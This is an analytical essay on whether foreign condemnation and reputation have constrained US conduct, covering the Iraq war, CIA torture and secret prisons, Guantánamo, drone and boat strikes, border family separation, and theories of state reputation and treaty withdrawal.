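Datta (2014), in *Anti-Americanism and the Rise of World Opinion*, rejects the view that the effects were small. Using several decades of surveys, he reports that countries whose publics were more hostile to the United States voted against it more often in the UN General Assembly. He also finds that public opinion explains what kind of support (political, logistical or military) governments gave the invasion.

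The invasion result agrees with Goldsmith and Horiuchi's, but the voting result needs more caution. Good Authority (2026), a website where political scientists analyze current events, points out that a fall in agreement doesn't show which side moved, since agreement would fall even if only the United States adopted a more extreme position and everyone else voted as before. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, adds that the State Department's voting figures give too much weight to issues on which the United States is in the minority.

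### Boycotts that hurt the critic

In a December 2004 poll, 20% of European and Canadian consumers said they were deliberately avoiding American products. Keohane and Katzenstein checked this against European sales of Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Nike. Between 2000–01 and 2003–04, the American companies' sales rose by an average of 49%, compared with 25% for Adidas, Cadbury Schweppes and Nestlé. They concluded that reports of damage from boycotts were highly exaggerated.

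But their comparison is flawed, because the American companies report sales in dollars and the others report theirs in euros, pounds and Swiss francs. The euro gained about 30% against the dollar between the two periods, which would account for all of McDonald's 28% increase if all its customers had paid in euros. The figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show that the American companies did better than their rivals.

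Tourism is harder to interpret. Visits to the United States fell by 20% between 2000 and 2003, twice as much as visits to Mexico or Canada did, but the September 11 attacks had made people afraid to fly there and visas had become harder to get. Keohane and Katzenstein compared nine countries and found no strong link between hostile opinion and lost visitors. Datta accounted for exchange rates and visa restrictions and found that American unpopularity did reduce tourism and the number of foreign students.

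The dispute with France is a closer test because the two countries traded heavily and neither government imposed sanctions. *Freedom Fries* (Michaels and Zhi 2010) estimates that worsening attitudes reduced trade between the United States and France by about 9%. Trade in the materials and parts that companies buy from each other fell by about 8%, so angry shoppers were not the only cause. In an earlier draft, Michaels and Zhi suggest that managers' own feelings about the other country affected whom they did business with.

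Much of this anger was American. Between February 2002 and March 2003, the share of Americans with a favorable view of France fell from 83% to 35%. French opinion of the United States fell less, from 63% to 43%. Two congressmen had French fries renamed "freedom fries" in the House of Representatives' cafeterias. A study of supermarket sales summarized by National Affairs found boycotts even of brands that only sounded French, and the boycotts were stronger in stores where more customers were US citizens.

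Davis and Meunier, in *Business as Usual?* (2011), dispute that trade suffered. They found that political tensions had no reliable effect on American trade with 152 countries from 1990 to 2004. During the quarrel over Iraq, American exports to France were about 5% lower than their model predicted, but exports to Britain, America's closest ally in the war, were 11% lower. They argue that companies have already spent too much on factories, suppliers and customers abroad to abandon them over a diplomatic dispute.

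Davis and Meunier looked for a dip that ended in 2003, when tensions eased. Michaels and Zhi tracked France's share of American trade with the eurozone to 2005. A slow loss of business would show up more clearly in Michaels and Zhi's data.

In 2003 France bought about 2% of American goods exports, while the United States bought about 7% of France's. If Michaels and Zhi are right that trade between the two countries fell by 9%, the United States lost about 0.2% of its goods exports and France about 0.6%. France, which had opposed the war, would have lost about three times as large a share of its exports as the United States did. A government thinking of condemning a much larger trading partner has to expect this kind of loss.

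### Were the opponents balancing American power?

The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 2005 that other countries had resisted the war through soft balancing, which means opposing a stronger state by nonmilitary means. In his view, major powers had long tolerated American strength because they did not think the United States would use it aggressively, and Bush's policy of preventive war damaged that reputation for restraint. These powers then used diplomacy to delay the war and deny it legitimacy, and countries near Iraq refused to let American forces use their territory. Pape expected such tactics to make American wars more expensive and reduce the number of countries willing to join the fighting. He also warned that governments that learned to cooperate in this way might eventually oppose the United States militarily.

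Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in the same issue of *International Security* that governments often oppose the United States for ordinary reasons, such as economic interests, regional security, domestic politics or a belief that a particular policy is wrong. Calling all of this "balancing" makes it seem like a reaction to American power. Schröder had an election to win and Turkey feared a Kurdish state on its border, so both could have acted the same way toward a weaker America.

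Keohane and Katzenstein trace the European Union's plans for its own military force to 1998 and 1999, well before the quarrel over Iraq. They think distrust of the American approach to terrorism encouraged further steps in 2003 and 2004. But Britain supported those steps while its soldiers were fighting alongside Americans in Iraq, so it can hardly have meant them as resistance to the United States.

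Later events also support Brooks and Wohlforth. The United States was still by far the strongest military power in 2009, when France returned to NATO's military command after an absence of more than forty years. In 2013 France was ready to join the United States in bombing Syria. If France had been resisting American power in 2003, it had little reason to stop, so its later cooperation is easier to explain if it had simply thought that invading Iraq was a mistake.

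Pape was right, though, that denying a war legitimacy can make it harder for the invader, whatever the motive. A government that sincerely objects to an invasion withholds as many soldiers as one that wants to weaken the invader.

### The bill

In the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorized, other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost. In 2003 the United States paid for almost everything itself. The Congressional Research Service calculated that Congress had provided about $800 billion for Iraq by 2011. Nearly 4,500 American troops died there. After the invasion, the rest of the coalition never had much more than 25,000 troops in Iraq, while the United States usually had at least 130,000.

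The lack of UN approval does not explain the whole difference. The 1991 war lasted six weeks and involved no occupation, and Saudi Arabia, which it had protected, and Kuwait, which it had freed, paid much of the cost. The United States would have had to do most of the work in Iraq even if the 2003 invasion had been popular.

Suppose that better relations would have brought another 20,000 foreign troops for five years, and that each would have replaced an American. Keeping a service member in Iraq cost roughly $400,000 a year, so the United States would have saved about $40 billion, or 5% of the $800 billion. It would have spent the rest even if nobody had condemned the invasion.

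Some partners also left early. In 2004, days after terrorist bombings in Madrid, Spanish voters removed the government that had sent troops to Iraq, and the new government withdrew all 1,300 that year. Italy left in 2006, also after a change of government. These departures slightly increased the American burden, but neither led the United States to reduce its own forces.

Obama's presidency shows that a better image could bring the United States only limited help from other countries. Datta notes that the main contributors to the international force in Afghanistan increased their support after he took office, and partly credits America's improved moral standing. In December 2009 Obama announced 30,000 more American troops, and other countries promised about 7,000. European opinion of the United States had recovered almost completely, yet the United States still supplied about four-fifths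 of the reinforcements.

### What changed American policy

A government may not change its conduct even when that conduct harms its country. Bush knew before the invasion that much of the world opposed it, and he went ahead. The harm that followed might still have influenced him or his potential successors.

Foreign opinion does not seem to have turned Americans against the war. European views of the United States collapsed in 2003, when American support for the war was at its highest. In March 2003, Gallup found that 23% of Americans thought sending troops was a mistake. By the spring of 2008, 63% thought so. In the meantime, American deaths mounted, and searches found no stockpiles of banned weapons. If foreign criticism had been the main cause, American support for the war should have started to fall sooner.

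Casualties did lose Bush votes. David Karol and Edward Miguel (2007) compared states with more and fewer dead and wounded, and estimated that without any casualties he would have won nearly 2% more of the national vote in 2004. He still won that election, but in 2006 his party lost both houses of Congress and Rumsfeld resigned. Bush then responded by sending about 30,000 more troops to Iraq.

In negotiations in 2008, the Iraqi government insisted that all American troops leave by the end of 2011, and Bush agreed. Obama's early opposition to the war had helped him win the Democratic nomination, but his administration later offered to keep several thousand troops in Iraq after the deadline. The Iraqi government would not ask its parliament to give the troops immunity from Iraqi law, so the troops left.

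This was a negotiation constraint in Grant and Keohane's sense, because the United States needed Iraq's consent, but reputation also contributed to it. Guards from the American security company Blackwater had killed 17 Iraqis in a Baghdad square in 2007, and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib was notorious. Few Iraqi politicians wanted to vote for immunity after that. Anger among Iraqis, whose cooperation the United States needed, affected American policy more than the much larger drop in the country's popularity in Europe.

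American leaders regarded a bad reputation as a problem. In a 2009 speech to the UN that Good Authority reproduces, Obama said that a belief in American unilateralism had fed anti-Americanism, which often served "as an excuse for collective inaction". Before using force in Libya in 2011, he obtained the Security Council's approval. But he was also reluctant to start another war in the Middle East, and sharing the work with allies was one way to limit American involvement.

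### Syria in 2013

In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent. Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and he prepared missile strikes. On August 29 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against supporting military action. Prime Minister David Cameron told members that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion. Many members doubted claims based on intelligence because the claims about Iraqi weapons had been false. Two days after the vote, Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval.

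Congress never voted on the proposed strikes on Syria. In a Pew poll, 48% of Americans opposed them and 29% supported them. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and about 1,300 tons of chemicals left the country or were destroyed over the following year.

Obama later explained his decision in interviews that the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg published in *The Obama Doctrine* (2016). He mentioned the British vote, the UN inspectors in Syria and his doubts about acting without Congress, but said the most important reason was that missiles could not destroy the chemical weapons themselves.

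The British vote is the clearest case of America's reputation after Iraq affecting the decision. Britain withheld its help partly because Washington and London had lost credibility in 2003. But the reputation at issue was for telling the truth about weapons, not for respecting human rights or international law. A former president's explanation of his own restraint is also weak evidence, because he has an interest in appearing thoughtful.

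NATO's 1999 war in Kosovo also lacked UN approval, and Russia and China condemned it, but it ended in eleven weeks without an American combat death. Four years later the United States again went to war without UN approval, this time in Iraq. The invasion went badly, and the next president was much more careful. This suggests that American leaders learned more from failure than from condemnation, although the Kosovo war also had far more support in Europe than the invasion of Iraq did.

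Later presidents have not treated UN approval as a requirement. In April 2017 Donald Trump fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base after another chemical attack, without asking the Security Council or Congress. In June 2025 he bombed Iran's nuclear sites, again without asking either. Both attacks were brief and involved no ground invasion, so they fit a fear of long occupations better than a fear of foreign disapproval.

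## Did outside criticism change how the United States treated foreign detainees and targets?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States imprisoned terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, its naval base in Cuba, while the CIA tortured others in secret prisons abroad. American drones later killed thousands of people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Nearly all of the people detained or killed were foreigners, who could not vote against the officials responsible. Foreign criticism could protect them only by persuading someone with influence over those officials, such as an ally, a judge or an American voter, to act.

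### Torture in military custody

In December 2002 Defense Secretary Rumsfeld approved stress positions, the removal of clothing and the use of dogs against prisoners at Guantánamo. Naval investigators alerted Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, who threatened to put his legal objections in writing. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval on January 15, 2003, more than a year before the public learned he had given it, and approved a milder list of techniques that April. Foreign criticism of the original techniques cannot explain the withdrawal, because nobody abroad knew about them.

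In January 2004 a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave Army investigators photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison near Baghdad. CBS broadcast them that April. The Army had therefore begun investigating before the photographs drew foreign criticism. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers, all of low rank.

The broadcast had more effect on the rules. Reporters looked for the policy behind the pictures, and in June they published a 2002 Justice Department opinion that had counted pain as torture only if it was nearly as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the opinion within weeks.

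The following year, Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnam had tortured as a prisoner of war, proposed a ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, whatever their nationality or location. An Army captain, Ian Fishback, wrote to him about abuses in Iraq, and more than two dozen retired officers backed the ban. The Senate passed it 90 to 9, and it became part of the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005. McCain also appealed to foreign opinion, arguing that abuse was hurting the United States in a war of ideas. But the same act tried to keep Guantánamo prisoners out of American courts, so Congress was hardly trying to satisfy foreign critics.

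In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled for Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver and whose lawyers included a Navy officer. It held, by 5 votes to 3, that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standards for prisoners applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. American law at the time made any breach of those standards a war crime, so interrogators now had to worry about prosecution. More than 400 British and European parliamentarians had filed a brief supporting Hamdan, but the majority relied on American military law and on treaties that the United States had ratified decades earlier. In October, Congress narrowed the list of breaches that counted as war crimes.

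### How the CIA lost its prisons

The CIA's program depended on other countries in a way the military's did not. Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices* reproduces the main findings of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 investigation. The CIA held at least 119 people and used what it called enhanced interrogation on at least 39 of them. This included waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and keeping prisoners awake for up to 180 hours. The committee concluded that the program had effectively ended by 2006 because of press disclosures, reduced cooperation from other countries, and legal and oversight concerns.

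The CIA's secret prisons abroad depended on the cooperation of host governments. The agency had to move its prisoners out of every host country except one, because the host government objected or the public found out. In November 2005 the *Washington Post* revealed that some of the prisons were in Eastern Europe, and by March 2006 the program was operating in only one country.

The CIA could not secretly hold its prisoners at American bases instead. It had moved prisoners out of Guantánamo in early 2004, after the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about detainees there. From early 2005 it asked the Defense Department to take many of its prisoners, without success. Allies' reluctance hurt the program so badly because American courts and officials had closed off the alternatives.

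Exposure still came too late for most of the victims. By the end of 2004 the CIA had detained at least 113 of the 119. At most six more people arrived over the next three years, so new detentions had fallen sharply before the *Post* published its story. The CIA was also running out of ideas about what to do with the people it held. Exposure and the loss of host countries are a much better explanation for why the prisons closed than for why the CIA stopped filling them.

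The courts did not stop the interrogations at once either. The CIA suspended its techniques after the Hamdan ruling, but it resumed them and last used them on November 8, 2007. Congress voted in early 2008 to hold the agency to the Army's interrogation manual, but President Bush vetoed the bill. The CIA held nobody after April 2008, so its prisons were already empty when President Obama imposed the Army's rules and ordered the prisons closed on January 22, 2009.

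Objections inside the CIA had achieved little. According to the National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released*, officers at the secret sites protested repeatedly, and one wrote that he intended to get off the train before it crashed. Their directors overruled them. The officers' complaints stayed in classified cables, whereas Mora, who had also objected, was a senior lawyer threatening to create a written record.

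Obama's order mattered more for what came later. Congress turned the order's limits on interrogation into law in 2015, with 78 senators in favor. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding, and early in his presidency a leaked draft order called for a review of whether to reopen CIA prisons. The administration then backed away from parts of it. Trump gave a practical explanation, saying he was impressed by the advice of James Mattis, his choice for secretary of defense, that cigarettes and beer worked better than torture. To bring back waterboarding, Trump would also have needed Congress to change the law.

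Sikkink (2013), in *The United States and Torture*, asked whether the spiral model, in which governments move from denial through concessions to compliance, fits the US case. The United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994 and told the UN's torture committee in 1999 that no emergency could justify torture. In the model's terms, it had fully accepted the norm before it went backward. What happened next resembled the model's sequence. Officials denied that their methods were torture, conceded some limits in 2005 and 2006, and renounced the methods under a new president. But the domestic pressure came from military lawyers, judges and senators, who already had power within the state. The return to compliance was also incomplete, since no senior official stood trial in the United States.

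### What torture cost the United States abroad

Mora later co-wrote *The Strategic Costs of Torture* (Johnson, Mora and Schmidt, 2016), which used leaked American diplomatic cables, court records and his own experience to argue that the damage torture did to the country outweighed the value of any intelligence it produced.

Their most telling example is the Netherlands. The Dutch army wanted to join the war in Afghanistan, but politicians feared a scandal if Dutch soldiers captured someone who ended up at Guantánamo. That fear helped delay parliamentary approval until early 2006, and parliament agreed only after Washington gave further assurances about the treatment of Afghan prisoners. An ally withheld something the United States wanted and got a promise about foreigners in exchange, but this doesn't show whether the promise improved any prisoner's treatment.

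Other allies limited their cooperation in smaller ways. British soldiers in Basra released a captured fighter because they did not trust American or Iraqi forces to treat him humanely. From late 2005 to 2007, Finland's parliament put off ratifying a treaty on extradition and legal cooperation. Britain began requiring American military planes to get permission to land, and Ireland imposed new notification rules at Shannon Airport, an important stop for troops crossing the Atlantic. In 2005 military lawyers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warned Mora that cooperation would keep declining as long as the torture continued.

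Most of these were delays and extra paperwork. The Dutch troops went, Finland ratified the treaty, and American planes kept landing at Shannon. Johnson and colleagues didn't have a count of requests granted and refused, and anyone searching leaked cables for harm will find complaints more easily than routine cooperation. Mora had also long opposed the policy. The examples show that some allies withheld some help over torture, but give little idea of how much help the United States lost overall.

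The damage may have been greater in Iraq. American officials who met in Kuwait in 2006 concluded that the abuse at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo was the main reason foreigners came to fight. Foreigners made up less than 10% of the insurgents, but American and Iraqi officials estimated that they carried out over 90% of the suicide bombings between 2003 and 2005. Some would surely have come anyway because they resented the invasion itself. But if the officials in Kuwait were even partly right, exposure made torture less useful to the United States as well as less respectable.

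Foreign legal action affected some of the people involved. Italy convicted 23 Americans in their absence for the CIA's 2003 kidnapping of a cleric in Milan. Police in Panama briefly held one of them, the CIA's former Milan station chief, in 2013. George W. Bush cancelled a trip to Switzerland in 2011, probably out of concern about prosecution. These were real inconveniences, but they came after the decisions that led to them.

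### What happened in the partner countries

Governments that had helped the CIA faced greater consequences than the United States did. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against five of them, and ordered Macedonia to pay €60,000 to a man its police had abducted for the CIA. Some also lost office. *The Political Costs of Abusing Human Rights* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2021) reports that voters punished left-of-center governments more severely than right-of-center ones for taking part, particularly in democracies. The author thinks left-wing voters had expected better protection of civil liberties. A small democracy asked to host another secret prison therefore has reasons to refuse that do not apply to its superpower partner.

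Autocratic partners faced no such courts or voters. In *Partners in Crime*, Schmidt and Sikkink examined whether working with the CIA was followed by more abuse at home. They compared 168 countries from 1992 to 2011, including 40 that had actively helped by kidnapping, holding or torturing suspects. Before the program, the partners' human rights records were on average about the same as other countries'. They then measured how much each group's record changed after cooperation began, relative to other countries over the same years, controlling for factors including wars, terrorist attacks, wealth, trade with the United States and American military aid.

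| Measure (higher means fewer abuses) | Change in autocratic partners | Change in democratic partners |
|---|---|---|
| Physical integrity rights, 0 to 8 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Disappearances, 0 to 2 | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| Political imprisonment, 0 to 2 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Fariss's score, adjusted for stricter monitoring | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The changes in autocratic partners are statistically significant, though only weakly for political imprisonment, while none of the changes in democratic partners is. This does not show that the two groups differed from each other. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that only the gap in disappearances is too large to attribute easily to chance. That result is more believable because the CIA itself used disappearance. Kenya, which had helped the CIA, rendered 85 refugees to Somalia in 2007, and Somali authorities passed them on to Ethiopia.

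Schmidt and Sikkink found no worldwide decline in compliance with the norm against torture. In *Breaking the Ban?* (2019), they also examined how the United States contested the norm and how other governments reacted, and again concluded that the damage was uneven. The norm seems to have weakened more in countries that helped the United States torture than in those that only watched. Foreign condemnation may have preserved the norm elsewhere, but the results would look the same if most governments had carried on as before.

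### The slow emptying of Guantánamo

Guantánamo has held about 780 men and boys since January 2002. 242 remained when President Obama took office, 41 when he left and 15 when President Biden left in January 2025. No new terrorism suspect had arrived since March 2008.

Pressure from friendly governments helped some prisoners early on. Britain objected to the planned military trials and had all nine of its citizens back by January 2005. Yemenis were the largest group still held in 2009, partly because their government had much less influence in Washington and partly because American officials feared that it could not keep track of released men.

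In 2008 the Supreme Court gave the prisoners a constitutional right to challenge their detention, which forced the government to justify holding each of them. Obama had promised to close the prison within a year, partly because it harmed America's image abroad, but American voters did not want the prisoners nearby and Congress blocked the closure. In May 2009 the Senate voted 90 to 6 against paying for it, and Congress later banned transfers to the mainland.

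### Drone strikes: rules that one president can undo

Killing became more common as detention became harder. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organization, counted 128 American drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010, compared with about 50 in all of Bush's presidency. Critics suspected that the government was killing people it no longer wanted to capture. But the supply of armed drones was also growing fast, so the timing alone does not show that the difficulty of detaining people caused the increase in strikes.

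In May 2013 Obama announced rules for strikes away from war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and there had to be near certainty that no civilian would die. Campaigners had been condemning drone strikes for years, and a UN expert had opened an inquiry into them that January. But officials had started writing the rules before the inquiry began, and had hurried in 2012 in case Obama lost the election and left his successor a program without limits. In March 2013 Senator Rand Paul spoke for nearly 13 hours against the program, but his subject was strikes on Americans at home.

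Strikes in Pakistan had already fallen to 50 in 2012, and fell again to 27 in 2013, so most of the drop came before the rules. Al-Qaeda had fewer leaders left to kill, and in late 2011 Pakistan had expelled American drones from one of its air bases after an American attack killed 24 of its soldiers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that Obama had secretly exempted Pakistan from the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat.

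The president alone set the rules, so a successor could change them. Trump loosened them in 2017, dropping the requirement of an imminent threat. That year the military carried out more than 120 strikes in Yemen, roughly three times as many as in 2016. In 2019 he ended the requirement that intelligence agencies publish figures on civilian deaths. Biden restored tighter rules in 2022, and Trump relaxed them again in early 2025. The ban on torture, which Congress had written into law, remained in force through the same changes of president.

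### Can criticism move American voters?

Experiments suggest that Americans care somewhat about the law. In a survey experiment reported in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, Wallace (2013) found that people were less willing to support torturing captured fighters when it broke a treaty. Sarah Kreps and Wallace (2016) found that objections based on international law reduced support for drone strikes more than arguments about whether the strikes worked.

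Outside experiments, public opinion changed little. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who thought torture of suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified rose from 43% in July 2004 to 49% in April 2009, the five years in which the most information about it became public. Approval of drone strikes was 56% in early 2013 and 58% in May 2015. Unlike participants in these experiments, the public also heard officials say that the policies saved lives.

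The victims' identity may also matter. OpenGlobalRights' *Is public opinion an effective constraint on torture?* describes a survey that asked roughly 1,200 Americans about painful interrogation, varying what they knew about the prisoner and the interrogators. The researchers argue that as long as xenophobia persists, elections will restrain torture much less than most people assume.

### Children at the border

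Voters reacted very differently in 2018, when the victims were children. That April the Trump administration announced it would prosecute everyone who crossed the Mexican border illegally, which meant taking children from parents who went to jail. In five weeks officials separated more than 2,300 children from the adults with them. In a June Quinnipiac poll, 66% of Americans opposed the policy and 27% supported it, although most Republicans were in favor.

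On June 18 the UN human rights chief called the policy unconscionable. On June 19 the United States left the Human Rights Council, mainly citing the council's treatment of Israel, and on June 20 Trump signed an order to keep families together. On June 26 a federal judge in San Diego ordered the government to reunite most of the families within 30 days.

Snyder counts this as a "firestorm of shaming" with unimpressive results. He seems to understate its effect on the declared policy, which lasted less than three months, but his verdict better describes what came afterward. Officials separated more than 1,000 additional children over the next two years, often citing a parent's criminal record, and some families spent years apart. In 2023 the government settled the lawsuit and agreed not to revive the policy for eight years.

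Most of the effective pressure came from Americans. Republican legislators and former first lady Laura Bush joined the critics, and reporters obtained a recording of children crying in a detention center. This fits Snyder's theory that criticism works better from inside a group than from outside. The children were also on American soil, where a judge could intervene. Families living under US drones in Yemen had neither that protection nor similar support from Americans.

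### Boat strikes and Guantánamo in 2025 and 2026

On September 2, 2025, the American military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs, killing 11 people. More strikes followed there and in the Pacific. The administration claimed to be at war with drug cartels, while the UN human rights chief said the strikes broke international law. Turse (2025), in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People in Ongoing Spree*, kept a public count of the deaths for the news site The Intercept. The count had passed 200 by August 2026.

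The military disclosed its 73rd strike on November 30, 2026. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that it was the first in more than a month and that the military did not identify the six people killed or give their nationalities. Another strike on December 5 raised the Associated Press's count to at least 248 dead, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026).

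The strikes have slowed from about nine a month to between three and four. The military disclosed 35 in the last four months of 2025 and 38 in the first eleven months of 2026. Foreign criticism is a poor explanation for the drop, since it was loud from the start. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, which removed one reason for the campaign, and smugglers may have changed their routes.

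Some allies held back intelligence. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected drug boats because it considered the strikes illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied the report. Colombia's president also ordered his security forces to stop sharing intelligence, but his ministers said within days that cooperation would continue. The heads of the Dutch intelligence services had said in October that they were becoming more selective about what they shared with the United States, though not only because of the strikes. None of this stopped the strikes. The United States can find boats in the Caribbean with its own aircraft, whereas the CIA needed Poland's consent to run a prison there.

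Domestic restraints were also weaker than in 2005. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. NBC News reported that other officials overruled the senior lawyer at the command responsible for the strikes when he questioned their legality. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the campaign. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the next month found that 51% of Americans opposed killing suspected traffickers without a court's involvement and only 29% supported it, but this opposition did not produce an uproar like the one that ended family separation. Ceder (2026) reports in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that the legal objections remained more than a year into the campaign.

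In January 2025 Trump also ordered the government to prepare to hold 30,000 migrants at Guantánamo. The first flights brought 178 Venezuelans. On February 20, while lawyers were suing for access to them, the government flew out all but one. The base held only hundreds of migrants in total during 2025. Holding people there was very expensive, at $100,000 a day per person by one senator's figure, so the plan may have failed because of its cost as much as the legal challenges.

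Fear of the courts may have influenced the treatment of boat crews too. When two men survived a strike in October 2025, the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador within days, although it had just tried to kill them as enemies in a war. If the military had kept them, a judge could have asked the government to prove that the war existed.

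## Does a damaged reputation make other states cooperate less?

Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence about drug boats with the United States because it thought American strikes on them were illegal, but this withdrew its help from only one policy. The United States would lose much more if the strikes also made governments reluctant to sign treaties with it, lend it bases or join its coalitions. Scholars disagree about whether distrust spreads in this way, and the fall in American standing in 2025 and 2026 gives them a new test.

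### One reputation or many?

Governments get better bargains when others trust them to keep their word. In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman treats a state's reputation as the largest sacrifice that others expect it to make to keep a promise. Suppose others expect one state to sacrifice up to 10 and another up to 4, and a certain treaty requires a sacrifice of 7 from each. Others expect the first state to comply, so a breach would damage its reputation. They expect the second state to break the treaty, so they would learn nothing new from a breach, while compliance would improve its reputation.

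In Guzman's model, a state earns no trust by keeping a promise that is easy to keep, such as a pact in which Iceland and Lesotho agree not to invade each other. A state also loses no trust by breaking a promise that everyone expected it to break. A government with a bad reputation therefore has less to lose from its next breach, so it may become harder to restrain as its reputation gets worse.

Guzman's later book, which Thompson reviewed, distinguishes reputation from two other reasons to keep a promise: reciprocity, the fear that partners will stop cooperating in return, and retaliation, the fear that they will punish the offender. A country that answers a tariff with a tariff may be retaliating without having changed its opinion of the other country.

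Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has many reputations. In their example, you hire a teenager you have known for years to build a website, and he fails. You conclude that he is bad at programming but still trust him to look after your house. States draw similarly narrow conclusions about each other. When a state breaks an agreement, others doubt only those of its agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke.

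This favors great powers. The United States is among the most valuable partners many countries have, so if one of them cheats the United States, that country's lesser partners can expect to be cheated too. But if the United States cheats a small country, its major partners can assume that it would take more care with them. Downs and Jones therefore expect reputation to protect powerful states the most, at least where members can shut an offender out of a treaty's benefits.

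Guzman answers that separate reputations still give states a reason to comply. A state with a good name in trade will want to keep it, whatever its record on the environment. But he also thinks that reputation changes a decision only when other considerations are almost balanced.

Neither theory deals much with abuse. Downs and Jones point out that scholars use "reputation" to mean both being an honorable member of the international community and being reliable, and that nobody has explained how the two are connected. For example, a government can torture prisoners and still pay its debts on time. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes one connection, that breaking international law can mark a state as a threat to others' security. This is more plausible for an invasion than for torture in a domestic prison.

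### Do governments judge others by their past?

Some scholars doubt that a state's past conduct matters much even in confrontations, where a reputation for standing firm should be valuable. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances, so they don't expect it to retreat again. Daryl Press studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American officials in the Cold War assessed their opponents during crises. He found that they considered military power and the interests at stake, and ignored whether the opponent had backed down before.

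Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that these studies begin too late, because by the time a crisis starts, leaders have already used the opponent's record to judge what it cares about. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's behavior over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for the islands. A historian who began with the invasion would miss that reasoning.

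A study of 2,332 military confrontations between 1816 and 2001 found that a country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Excluding the challenger to which it had yielded reduced the increase from over 100% to about 60%, so other states also seemed to learn from the episode, though less than the original challenger did. A change of leader did not appear to erase the effect.

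Some of this may have nothing to do with reputation. A government that yields because its army is falling apart will attract challengers who have noticed that weakness, and the study's broad index of national power could easily miss it. One version of the comparison controls for lasting differences between pairs of countries, but no version controls for a sudden decline.

A reputation for resolve is also a poor guide to the effects of shaming, because a ruthless state may look more resolute than a decent one. Research on alliances is more relevant. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite evidence that states seek out partners that honor their alliances and give them better terms.

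### Why a dominant state might need approval

Finnemore (2008) argues in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* that a state with far more power than any other often fails to get its way because it needs others to accept its power as legitimate to use it effectively. Only others can grant this acceptance, so a dominant state that seeks it gives them some influence. It often does so by creating institutions, which then develop rules and purposes of their own that it finds hard to control.

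Principles also invite hypocrisy. Finnemore thinks a little hypocrisy is useful because it lets a state combine its ideals with its interests, but she thinks unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the state's legitimacy. In a 2013 article, excerpted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), she and Henry Farrell call hypocrisy central to American soft power, since most of the world lives in an order that the United States built and justified with liberal principles. They argue that leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden threatened that order by making it harder for allies to overlook what the United States was doing.

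On this account, exposure harms a dominant state by revealing its hypocrisy. The state can respond by behaving better or by giving up the principle it violated. *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Romero and Patrick 2026), describes something like the second response. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush at least offered legal justifications for the wars in Kosovo and Iraq, while the second Trump administration has shown open disdain for legal limits on its use of force. Critics can't easily embarrass a government by holding it to a standard that it rejects. If Finnemore is right, such a government will still have to offer other states more in return for their help, but she argues from theory and does not estimate how much more.

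### What leaving a treaty costs

Averell Schmidt, who studied the CIA's partner governments with Sikkink, measured one kind of lost cooperation in *Damaged Relations*. He collected 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN from 1945 to 2010, along with the withdrawals. He focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that continued without it, because one departure often prompts others.

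He measures a government's cooperation with the departing state by counting how many of that state's existing treaties the government ratifies each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so it scored 4 toward the United States.

Schmidt then compared the treaty's remaining members with countries outside it, before and after the withdrawal. In his simplified illustration, members ratify an average of 1.5 treaties each with the departing state beforehand and 0.5 afterward, while outsiders go from 1 to 0.5. Ratifications fall by 1 among members and by 0.5 among outsiders, so the withdrawal accounts for the extra 0.5. In the real analysis, he matched each member with outsiders that had similar power, trade, levels of democracy and histories of cooperation with the departing state.

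Over the seven years from the withdrawal, members' ratifications fell by 7.9% relative to those of outsiders. Without the withdrawal, the roughly 25 members of an average treaty would together have ratified 368 treaties that the departing state had already joined. The estimate implies that they ratified about 29 fewer.

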